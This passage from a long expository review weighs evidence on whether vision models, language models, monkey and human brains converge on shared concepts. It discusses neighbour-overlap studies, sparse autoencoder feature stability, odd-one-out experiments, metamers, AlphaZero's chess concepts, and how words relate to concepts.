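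The overlap within pairs of vision models and within pairs of language models held steady when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set in the same way, so a larger set does not make agreement impossible. The overlap between vision and language models also held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the set, to include the nearest 1% of items. They conclude that the two kinds of network agree about the broad categories of things in the world but arrange the members of each category differently. Koepke and colleagues accept that an overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance with 15 million items, but reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

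The mathematics of natural latents suggests why the agreement might be coarse. We can usually tell from either a picture of a car or its caption that the subject is a car, so the category is close to redundant across the two. The car's pose is visible only in the picture, and the maker's name may appear only in the caption. A network given only pictures or only captions isn't guaranteed to represent information found only in the other.

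It is unclear whether agreement will keep rising as models become more capable. Koepke and colleagues found that it levelled off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that it keeps rising for newer models, provided the captions are clean and informative. The two results concern slightly different things, since Koepke and colleagues mainly object that even richer captions don't produce agreement in fine detail. Herbst and colleagues also found that separately trained vision and language models can agree more closely than models trained to match pictures with text. Even so, vision and language models agreed much less with each other than two models of the same kind did.

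### What the agreement consists of

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that networks share a list of which things have which attributes. This could explain why networks agree about neighbours more than about distances, if they do. Each network represents an item approximately as a sum, with one term for each attribute. Networks can give an attribute different strengths and represent it in different ways, but they all represent a dog as having fur.

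Suppose a dog has the attributes *animal*, *furry* and *outdoors*, a cat has *animal*, *furry* and *indoors*, and a truck has *machine*, *wheeled* and *outdoors*. We can score how similar two things are by multiplying their strengths on each attribute they share and adding the results. In a network that gives every attribute a strength of 1, the dog scores 2 with the cat and 1 with the truck. In another network that gives *animal* and *furry* a strength of 0.9 and *outdoors* a strength of 1.2, the dog scores 1.62 with the cat and 1.44 with the truck. The cat is the dog's nearest neighbour in both networks, but by a much smaller margin in the second.

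Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea on 30 sets of representations from vision models, language models and models that handle both. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If the features correspond to shared attributes, networks should agree more after this rewriting. Neighbour overlap rose for most pairs, especially between vision and language. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models of the same kind, which may agree partly because of shared quirks that the rewriting removes.

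They attribute some of the remaining disagreement to the models having seen too few examples. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than rare ones. The loss of agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how the error in an average shrinks as the number of examples grows. The trend remained when they compared nouns, verbs and adjectives separately.

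Huh and colleagues had suggested a different common target, a table of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. The entry for things x and y is log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]. Bangachev and colleagues object that this table may differ between sets of data. For example, cows and grass might well appear together more often in photographs than in sentences. Their own account has the advantage of explaining why models' agreement on neighbours differs from their agreement on distances, but it has only been tried on models with up to four billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), whereas the largest language models have more than a trillion.

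### Whether networks share individual features

Two networks could arrange animals very similarly without either having a separate internal variable for *insect*. Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to finding such variables, because researchers can often tell what a feature responds to. If the features are concepts that the network uses, running the tool on it twice should produce the same ones.

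Sparse autoencoders, which divide a network's activity into features, often find different features in the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random numbers that set their starting point. With about 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Some types of sparse autoencoder were more consistent than others. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, but doubt that they form a complete list of what the network uses.

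The 30% measures agreement between two runs on the same network, not agreement between networks. It also depends on the tool's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across runs when the tool could use 64 features at a time and had learned from a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With 128 features at a time the figure was about 56%, and with 256 it was close to zero. The paper also describes a method for predicting from a single run which features would be stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the method picked the stable one about 87% of the time.

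Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare details of wording. But the unstable features aren't just noise, because a group of them may cover the same small region of the network's space in every run, even though each run divides the region differently. Similarly, if one surveyor maps a field by measuring north and east and another by measuring northeast and northwest, any position on one map can be converted exactly to the other.

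The stable features fit Wentworth's expectation that a learner will find distinct concepts, such as a gear's speed or its temperature, rather than a blend of the two. For the unstable features, the network's activity seems to determine which quantities belong together, but not how to separate them into individual features. A different tool might still reveal a reason to prefer one division.

There is less evidence about whether individual features recur across networks. Bangachev and colleagues matched the features of two networks one to one, choosing the matching that gave the highest correlation. That correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the result for shuffled items, so chance can't explain it, but it doesn't show what share of features have a close counterpart. Koepke and colleagues mention earlier work by Dravid and others, who found units for similar visual concepts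 in vision models with different designs, tasks and training data. Some individual features evidently recur, but a good overall match in similarity structure doesn't prove that most of them do.

### Shared data and shared designs

Many of the vision models in these tests learned from people's words as well as from pictures. Of the five families that Gröger and colleagues used, one had learned to predict labels people had given to pictures, and two came from CLIP, which was trained on pictures with their captions. Only MAE and DINOv2 had learned from images alone. Because CLIP learned from captions, its agreement with a language model is weak evidence that vision and language converge independently. Bangachev and colleagues point out that MAE agreed surprisingly little with other models in the original study. However, Koepke and colleagues' 0.135 came from DINOv2, so captions in the training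 data can't account for all the agreement.

Even networks trained only on images learn from what people chose to photograph, and writers tend to choose the same sorts of things. The world partly shapes these choices, since nobody would photograph or write about dogs if there were none. Agreement between networks could therefore reflect real structure, but only in the part of the world that interests people. It is better evidence that machines will learn human concepts from human data than that any capable mind would form those concepts.

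Differences in data and training also change how well networks agree. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite work by Zeyu Li and others that identified overlapping data and tasks as a cause of similar representations. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), the effect of data was large for a small text model that learns to predict the representation of one view of something from another view, instead of predicting the next word. When trained on the texts that accompany 50 million web images, a version with 33 million parameters scored 0.125 on Huh and colleagues' test, about the same as language models with three and seven billion parameters. When trained on captions from the photo site Flickr, it scored only 0.034.

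On the same texts, the new method needed 21.6 million training examples to reach the agreement that next-word prediction reached with 900 million, so size and general capability are evidently not the only things that bring networks together. The paper also proves that if pictures and texts show the same world, and the training examples pair up the same states of that world, the two learning problems have the same solution apart from a rotation. This explains clearly how convergence could happen, but the condition is hard to meet because captions leave out much of what a picture shows.

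Networks can also be alike because of how people build them. All 17 vision models in You and colleagues' study were transformers, the design that most current language models also use. Usama and Chang compared trained language models with untrained versions. The untrained models were more alike, with a centred kernel alignment of 0.864 against 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap, which a network's width hardly affects, was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435.

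Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their agreement must come from their design and from the test items, which were 800 questions from four standard tests. Questions from the same test often look similar, and a network with random connections probably still responds similarly to them. Usama and Chang conclude that the agreement left after training is a residue of shared design and shared data. That doesn't quite follow, because training could remove one source of agreement and add another. But because untrained networks also agree, a score above the shuffled baseline isn't enough to show that two networks have learned the same thing. Surface resemblance is a less likely explanation for agreement between a vision model and a language model, since a picture looks nothing like its caption.

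In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement between networks changed during training. They studied world models, which are networks that predict how their surroundings will change after an action. They trained several in five simulated environments, with tasks such as finding a way through a maze and moving a rope. The predictors all had the same design but received their input from different vision models. After one round of training, the predictors usually agreed with one another less than their vision models did. By the tenth round, their agreement had often risen again. A shared task can therefore produce similarity that doesn't simply come from the input.

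The predictor that received its input from ResNet, an older vision model that is not a transformer, did not converge with the others. Li and colleagues think this shows that design limits convergence. But this predictor was also worse at most of the tasks. It succeeded in 26% of attempts to push an object into place, compared with 68% to 90% for the others. A defender of the hypothesis could say that it failed to converge because it hadn't learned the environment well enough. Separating the two explanations would require models of different designs that perform equally well.

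### What networks do with what they share

Two networks may represent a question in similar ways and still answer it differently. Usama and Chang divided each language model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, from the model's activity, whether its answer would be correct. Centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

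The models also agreed more on hard problems than on easy ones. The score was 0.897 for problems that most models got wrong and 0.830 for those that most got right, and neighbour overlap showed a similar gap. If convergence came from an increasingly accurate picture of the world, we would expect more agreement on easy problems. This did happen in mathematics, where the score was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas common-sense questions allow many routes to the right answer. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

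In another experiment, Usama and Chang looked for information that models share about whether an answer will be correct. A classifier trained on one model could predict another model's successes with 66% accuracy. When they removed this information from the models, only 1.5% of answers changed in one version of the test and 5.5% in another. They conclude that the models share the information but hardly use it.

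This result is weaker than it seems, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. The classifier had therefore found very little information, and removing it should change few answers. The 1.5% also comes from only five problems, the ones that all 14 models in the main group had solved. The result shows that one piece of shared information has little influence on the answers, but the rest of what the models share may still matter.

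How a network uses a state is also relevant to what the state represents. Landau and Keren accept that networks may develop similar and useful structures, but deny that this shows the networks are learning the structure of reality. Measures of agreement can't settle whether a state stands for dogs or for dogs and badly lit horses. Landau and Keren see Gröger and colleagues' correction as support for their objection, but the correction addresses a different problem. Shuffling can show that a match is unlikely to be accidental, but even a match that is certainly not accidental doesn't settle whether the state also stands for badly lit horses.

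Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting or helping the system respond to. In older versions, functions come from evolution, so language models would have no representations, and neither would Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well. On his view, Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but would acquire it as he acted and learned from the results. Training could give a neural network's states content in the same way.

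Suppose two networks control gates on different farms, and each has an internal state that occurs for dogs at any time and for horses at dusk. The first farmer wants to let in only dogs and corrects the network whenever a horse gets through. The second wants to let in dogs at any time and horses at dusk. The state represents dogs in the first network, so opening the gate for a horse at dusk is a mistake there but correct in the second network. The distances between internal states for different inputs could be identical in the two networks, and a researcher would have to look at the gates and the training to find the difference.

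## How far human concepts match those of machines and other animals

Monkeys can't read captions or labels, so any categories they share with people did not come from human language. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) compared how monkey and human brains respond to the same 92 pictures. Each picture showed one thing on its own, such as a face, an animal, a body part, a natural object or an artefact.

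The recordings came from inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual region that responds to objects. Electrodes recorded 674 single neurons in two monkeys, and a scanner measured blood oxygen in 316 small blocks of tissue in four people. Neither species had to sort the pictures. The monkeys kept their eyes on one spot while about ten pictures a second flashed past, and the people watched for a colour change in a small cross.

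No one could match individual monkey neurons to blocks of human brain tissue, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared distances between responses, as in the example of the five animals on a line. Across the 4,186 pairs of pictures, the distances in monkeys and people had a correlation of 0.49. In both species, responses to animate things differed from responses to inanimate ones, and faces and bodies formed separate groups among the animate things. The analysis used no predefined categories. The groups were almost absent from the early visual areas of the human brain, and simple measures of colour and outline didn't produce them either, so they didn't just reflect which pictures look alike.

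| Pictures compared | Correlation between monkey and human distances |
|---|---|
| All 92 | 0.49 |
| Animate things | 0.51 |
| Inanimate things | 0.20 |
| Human faces and bodies | 0.66 |
| Animal faces only | 0.12 |
| Human faces only | −0.05 |

In the table, the two species agree most about human faces and bodies together (0.66), but the agreement disappears when only the faces are compared. Much of it presumably comes from both species separating faces from bodies. The comparison of faces included only 12 human faces, so it could have missed a weak match. But the human brains also distinguished human faces from one another more sharply than the monkey brains did, which makes sense if each species is better at telling its own members apart. The species agreed least about pictures of an eggplant and the back of a head, the same two that the human participants had called ambiguous.

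Monkeys and people inherited this part of the brain from a common ancestor, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds in general. Agreement between more distantly related species would be stronger evidence. Pigeons are more distant relatives, but people trained them to find cancer in X-rays by choosing the category and rewarding correct answers. Their success shows that pigeons can learn the category, but not that they would form it on their own.

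One brain region's response is also only part of a concept. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) asked people how similar various objects are. Activity in inferior temporal cortex predicted the answers better than activity in other visual areas did. But people also distinguished humans from other animals and natural things from man-made ones, and these distinctions were weak or missing in inferior temporal activity. A monkey's activity in this region could therefore match a human's perfectly even if the monkey didn't make those distinctions.

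### The odd one out

Researchers can compare people with machines by asking both which of three objects is least like the other two, so neither has to define anything. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put about 4.7 million of these questions to each of two models and compared the answers with 4.7 million human answers from an earlier study. The questions covered 1,854 objects, which allow more than a billion sets of three. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision received photographs, as the people had.

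Du and colleagues then looked for a small number of properties, or dimensions, that would account for the answers. Every object gets a strength of zero or more on each dimension. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their strengths, as with the dog, cat and truck in the previous section. The probability that c is the odd one out among a, b and c is

e^s(a,b) / (e^s(a,b) + e^s(a,c) + e^s(b,c)).

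A program adjusts the strengths until the probabilities fit the answers. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

An invented example shows the effect of a missing dimension. Suppose a fire extinguisher and a helmet each score 1 on *protective*, and the fire extinguisher and a tomato each score 1.2 on *red*. The extinguisher has a similarity of 1 with the helmet and 1.44 with the tomato, while the helmet and tomato have a similarity of 0. Someone who uses both dimensions picks the helmet as the odd one out 53% of the time and the tomato 34%. A model with no dimension for red picks the tomato 58% of the time and the helmet 21%.

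Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number in the human study. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. With so many objects, a correlation that high would rarely occur by chance. But 0.4 is a lenient standard for calling two dimensions the same, because at that level one accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

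All three systems had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and black, and for some shapes, such as tubular ones. The models had dimensions for vegetables, livestock, headwear and frozen treats that people lacked. In some cases one system had divided things more finely. People had one dimension for fluids, while Gemini had one for fluids and another for containers. Gemini also had a dimension for insects, which overlapped with two human ones, *animal-related* and *disgusting*.

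People have the concept *vegetable*, but it is missing from their list because a broader food dimension was enough to predict their choices. Similarly, a colour missing from a model's list doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. ChatGPT worked from descriptions that mostly left out colour, but Gemini saw the photographs and still had no dimension for red. Gemini may resemble the blind participants who could name the colours of fruit but didn't sort by them.

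*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports a similar comparison with VGG-16, an older network that classifies photographs. It found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, but most of the human ones concerned what a thing is or what it is for, while most of the network's were visual or mixed. VGG-16 had learned from labels that people gave to photographs, so a network can evidently learn to apply human labels correctly while grouping things on a largely different basis.

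### Feelings, smells and movements

Agreement between people and language models depends heavily on which aspect of a concept is tested. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by thousands of people. Seven of the scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Six covered the senses, including how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered movements of parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

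For each scale, Xu and colleagues asked whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence of a worse match.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because people disagree with one another. Suppose half the variation in each person's ratings is shared and half is personal. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.5, and each person's ratings correlate at √0.5, or about 0.71, with the shared opinion. A model whose ratings also correlate at 0.71 with the shared opinion will pass, because its ratings will correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, with each person's. So the 16 passes on the general scales don't show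 a perfect match, and the failures on smell and movement are stronger evidence of a mismatch than they first appear.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings don't show which explanation is correct. On at least some scales, the models were also asked how people would rate the word, so a good score shows that a model can predict human reactions, which is possible without having those reactions.

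Learning from pictures seems to help models match human concepts. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on the scales that people associate with seeing, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement. The figure was 26% when Gemini was compared with PaLM. But GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Gemini failed all 11 bodily scales despite being trained on pictures.

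Even when people and a language model agree overall about a property of words, they can differ on particular kinds of words. *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (Osaka University, 2026) describes how Hiromichi Hagihara and colleagues compared human and model ratings of words that English-speaking children learn early. People and the model largely agreed on how concrete the words are, but agreed much less on how closely a word's sound resembles its meaning, as it does in "buzz". For prepositions and conjunctions, people's concreteness ratings varied widely, while the model rated all of these words low.

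### Good and bad examples of a category

Most people consider an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash. Psychologists call this typicality. Two systems can agree on what is a fruit without agreeing on which fruits are typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues tested both kinds of agreement using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s.

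Researchers took numerical representations of a set of items from more than 40 language models and, for each model, had a program divide the items into as many groups as people use. They scored how well these groups matched human categories on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. However, most models' measures of how typical each item is of its category had a rank correlation below 0.2 with people's ratings.

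The low figure for typicality may exaggerate the difference. A language model first represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, which later layers adjust to fit the context. Shani and colleagues calculated their typicality figures from the fixed lists. Results also depend on how researchers measure similarity, as Du and colleagues found with 48 objects. Similarities inferred from the choices of Qwen2-VL, a model that handles pictures and text, correlated with human similarities at 0.70, but distances inside its visual part correlated at only 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the two methods gave nearly the same result, 0.51 and 0.49. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

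They also claim that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β · D,

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is, D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and a lower L is better. By this measure the models' categories came out close to optimal and the human ones did not. That seems to conflict with the colour words of the World Color Survey, which were nearly as efficient as possible.

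The conflict may come from the choice of distances. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured the distance between colours by how different they look to people. Shani and colleagues' formula uses distances inside the model, and the program that formed the model's groups was designed to keep those same distances small. This would put human categories at a disadvantage, however well they served the people who use them. The result is stronger evidence for a difference in how people and models space things than for inefficiency in people.

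### Predicting brain activity from a model

Other researchers compare language models with human brains. In most of these studies, a person reads or listens to a text in a scanner, and a model receives the same text. The researchers fit a formula that predicts brain activity as a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, then test it on recordings they did not use for fitting. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent studies and found that larger and more capable models tend to predict brain activity better. They take this as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since a brain and a network should become more similar as both come to represent the world more accurately.

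However, a larger model may fit better simply because it has more numbers to fit with, just as a wider network scores as more similar by chance. In work the review describes, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size. After this correction, larger models did no better, and the contribution of training sometimes shrank as size increased. In another study in the review, Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training made the models better at predicting text but hardly any better at predicting brain activity.

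Fitting a formula is also more forgiving than comparing distances, because the formula can stretch some of the model's dimensions and ignore others. When Du and colleagues compared distances, ChatGPT's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the human dimensions did, but about 90% as well when they fitted a formula. ChatGPT's dimensions contained much of the information needed to match brain activity, but weighted it differently.

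### Agreement that fails on strange cases

Experiments with ordinary photographs may overestimate how well a machine's concepts match ours, because two concepts can agree on familiar cases and differ on unusual ones. Two friends might agree about which animals are insects until they find a spider and only one of them calls it an insect. Researchers can look for such disagreements deliberately by constructing unusual pictures.

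One kind of unusual picture is an ordinary photo with a faint pattern added. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a photo of an apple that a classifier confidently labels a toaster after a change people can barely see. The classifier treats the pattern as strong evidence of a toaster, so its concept of a toaster covers pictures that no person would include. Such pictures don't appear in ordinary tests.

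The essay also describes a remedy by Stanislav Fort and colleagues. They trained classifiers on stacks of copies of the same picture, from sharp to very coarse, and required the same answer at every scale. A faint pattern visible only in the sharp copy can no longer determine the answer. These classifiers still make mistakes, but the changes needed to fool them make sense to people. When a picture of a cloud is altered so that it is classified as a mountain, the cloud gains a dark outline and its white becomes snow. An elephant altered to be classified as a dinosaur turns green and grows spikes.

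The photographs and labels were of the usual kind, so the difference came from how the classifier handled scale. A network could learn the human-like version of *mountain*, but an ordinary network didn't. This favours the essay's view that convergence depends on what learners share. Wentworth could reply that a classifier that misses faint patterns is not yet capable enough, and that correcting this moved it towards the human concept rather than a third one.

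A second method is to find different inputs that a network treats as the same. A screen mixes red and green light to make a yellow that people cannot tell from pure yellow light, and psychologists call such indistinguishable pairs metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks that recognise pictures or sounds. They adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activity at one stage of the network as a natural picture or sound did. When they matched the activity at a late stage, people often could not recognise the result. For example, a network might respond in nearly the same way to a photograph of a dog and to something that looks to us like static.

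Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, and those they did recognise were mostly ones that people could also recognise. This suggests that many of the differences between networks and people are quirks of single networks rather than features that all networks share. The networks may well have a common core that people have too.

The comparison slightly favors people, because researchers can calculate how each small change to a picture affects a network, which makes its weak points easy to find, and they can't do the same for a brain. People may have similar weak points that nobody has found, but human and machine concepts still wouldn't match unless those weak points were the same.

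### Copied concepts

Machines may have copied much of their agreement with people from human writing. If writers use "robin" and "sparrow" in similar sentences, a program that learns to predict those sentences has to treat the two words alike, even if it could never have grouped the birds by itself. Its agreement is therefore not independent support for the category, just as the man in Wittgenstein's example can't check what his morning paper said by buying a second copy.

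Several results suggest that models match human concepts in large part because they copy them from human writing. Shani and colleagues found that Word2Vec and GloVe, simple programs that represent a word by the words that appear near it, matched human categories about as well as much larger modern models. The categories must therefore be easy to recover from text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text form concepts that predict human judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity. It presents this as evidence that contact with the world is unnecessary, which is true for learning concepts that people have already written about.

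Networks that learn without text match human concepts much less closely. Du and colleagues found that SimCLR, which learned from pictures without labels, formed hardly any dimensions for what things are or what they are for. *When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, reports that vision networks generally miss the way people arrange concepts in levels, from the specific to the general, and have trouble relating things that belong together but look different. The AligNet method brings the networks closer to people by building in human semantic structure, which would be unnecessary if pictures alone were enough to produce it.

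In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky gave language models random, invented colour-naming systems and used each round of answers as the examples for the next, much as Xu, Dowman and Griffiths had done with people. The systems became more efficient over the rounds, as human ones do. But only Gemini 2.0 produced the wide range of simple and complex systems found in human languages, while the other models settled on simple ones. The models may have reached efficient categories through the same general pressures as people, or because their training data contained a great deal about colours. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

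Concepts copied from human text are not arbitrary, since people write about robins and sparrows in similar ways largely because the birds are similar. But text, like photographs, reflects human interests, so we can't use the model to learn what a learner without those interests would have noticed.

Monkeys' brains separate animate from inanimate things without any text, so this division at least doesn't depend on language. Language models make the same division without a primate brain, but they learned from text written by people, who have primate brains, so they don't show that the division can arise independently of such brains. To rule out both language and primate brains as the source, we would need a learner with neither the text nor the brain, trained on something other than photographs that people chose to take.

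### Chess concepts that champions lacked

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, comes close to being such a learner in the small world of chess. People gave it the rules, and it learned only by playing against itself. It plays better than any person, so it may have concepts that people lack. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for them in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

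AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuations it preferred with worse ones from the same position, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept and tested whether another network could learn it. To do this, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether this network chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. They also tested whether the concept was new to people, keeping it only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games captured it better than the patterns in human games did.

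Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions to some of these positions, all four did better on new ones.

The study had only four players, so it is hard to say how much of their improvement came from learning particular concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A grandmaster who finds the right move also may not sort positions as the network does. Still, the result fits Maxwell's comparison with zero. People had studied chess for centuries without using these ideas, yet the best players seem able to learn them from examples. That is easier to reconcile with the view that different minds use different parts of a stock of good concepts than with the view that every capable mind reaches the same set.

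The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Schut and colleagues discarded any concept that the weaker network failed to learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones that were hardest to teach.

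## How words relate to concepts and what they leave out

The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had to study chess positions, because nobody had words for its ideas. People have unnamed concepts in ordinary life too. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *The mapping between the mental and the public lexicon*, suggest that most of us have a concept of *uncle-or-aunt*. We know how uncles and aunts are related to us and roughly how they are likely to treat us, whichever sex they are, but English has no single word that covers both. French has no word for "sibling", but French speakers may well have the concept.

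Words and concepts don't match one to one, so we can't list a person's concepts by listing her vocabulary. "Snake" and "serpent" express the same concept, and "bank" can express two different ones. "It" expresses no concept and only stands in for something the listener has to identify. "Near" expresses only part of a concept, since a school two miles from a house may be near it for a driver but not for a child on foot.

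One word can also cover several related roles that usually occur together. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, an essay that treats categories as clusters of similar things, gives *mother* as an example. Most mothers conceive, give birth to and raise a child, but an egg donor, a surrogate and an adoptive mother each do only part of this. According to the essay, a definition only has to lead the listener to the right cluster. "Feathered flying things" does this for birds, even though penguins don't fly. A word or definition can therefore work well while leaving out most of what the speaker knows about the thing it refers to.

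### Senses made for the occasion

A word's sense also changes from one use to the next. In one of Sperber and Wilson's examples, Mary asks Peter to open a bottle. He will probably uncork it, but in unusual circumstances she might want him to saw off the bottom. Opening a washing machine normally means opening its lid, but if Peter is a plumber, it could mean unscrewing the back. No dictionary could list every such sense. The verb's object doesn't determine the sense either, since the washing machine is the same in both cases.

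Suppose Peter then asks whether Mary wants to go to the cinema, and she says, "I'm tired." People who are slightly tired often enjoy films, so this answers his question only if she means that she is tired enough to stay at home. If he thinks she is making excuses, he can say that she isn't *that* tired, without denying that she is tired. We could paraphrase her answer as "too tired to want to go to the cinema", though this is more definite than what she said. If she says the same words in a museum, a paraphrase is harder to find. She might be enjoying the visit less, or want to cut it short, or hope that Peter will admit he is tired too.

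In a restaurant in Italy, Mary says that she loves Italian food. She is a vegetarian, and she learned most of what she knows about Italian food at a restaurant at home that serves tofu pizza. Her concept of Italian food leaves out many Italian dishes and includes some that no Italian would recognise. Peter understands what she means because he has eaten with her at the restaurant at home.

Sperber and Wilson conclude that a word is a piece of evidence about the concept the speaker has in mind. Sometimes that concept is the word's literal meaning, but they don't think listeners start by assuming that it is.

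A critic could say that Mary and Peter need only the ordinary concept of tiredness and an understanding of the whole situation. Sperber and Wilson count something as a concept only if it lasts, and they agree that most of these special senses are soon forgotten. Mary may never think about her particular tiredness again. A mood you recognise in a friend can be better evidence for unnamed concepts. You may know how it will affect both of you but have no word for it, and if you recognise it again months later, when you have forgotten the earlier occasions, you probably have a lasting concept of it.

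### Are there more concepts than words?

Sperber and Wilson believe that people have many times more concepts than words. Jerry Fodor had argued in 1975 for something close to a one-to-one match. His opponents thought that most words abbreviate definitions, so that "kill" stands for "cause to die". Fodor pointed out that "kill" should then be harder to understand than "die", and it isn't. He inferred that most words express a single concept each. Sperber and Wilson accept this, but even if nearly every word has its own concept, many concepts may still have no word.

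They also compare how quickly words and concepts appear. A new word has to spread through a community, and they guess that fewer than a dozen a year became established in most communities in history. A person can form a new concept alone, perhaps a few times a day, and three a day would add up to more than a thousand a year.

Both numbers are guesses, and the comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because a child inherits all the words that earlier generations established. At a dozen a year, a language would gain 12,000 words in a thousand years. *What does it take to learn a word* mentions an estimate that children learn up to nine new words a day before kindergarten, which is faster than Sperber and Wilson's guess for new concepts. Their argument about memory is more convincing. It helps to store together information that we will need together. If we could do this only for topics our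 language had a word for, our memories would work less well, with no obvious benefit.

How many concepts people have depends on what counts as a concept. People may be able to tell millions of colours apart, while English has a few hundred colour terms and only about a dozen in frequent use. Sperber and Wilson don't rely on this comparison, because someone who sees that two shades of vermilion differ doesn't necessarily form a lasting concept of each.

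If they are right, a person has more concepts than she can communicate, and she can communicate more concepts than there are established word meanings. She may recognise a particular kind of pain that she could never explain to anyone. She can explain *uncle-or-aunt* in a few words, although no single word means this, and she has a word for *aunt*. Concepts can also be more or less communicable. Mathematicians can share some concepts exactly, while other concepts differ from person to person but are similar enough for people to act together.

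Research on word meanings covers only a small and probably atypical part of the concepts people think with. A word is unlikely to last unless people can use it in roughly the same way, though how closely they agree has to be measured. People can keep using a concept that has no name without agreeing on it, so unnamed concepts may well differ more from person to person.

### Eight concepts and four words

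A hypothetical example shows how much information can be lost when people have too few words, and how much more is lost when they use those words differently. Suppose two people have the same eight concepts, and the speaker is equally likely to have any of them in mind, so the listener starts with three bits of uncertainty. The two people share only four words, each covering two concepts.

| Word | Speaker's concepts | Listener's concepts |
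|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| B | 3, 4 | 3, 5 |
| C | 5, 6 | 4, 6 |
| D | 7, 8 | 7, 8 |

If the listener used the words exactly as the speaker does, each word would narrow eight concepts to two. It would convey two of the three bits needed to identify the concept, and a listener who guessed between the remaining two would be right 50% of the time.

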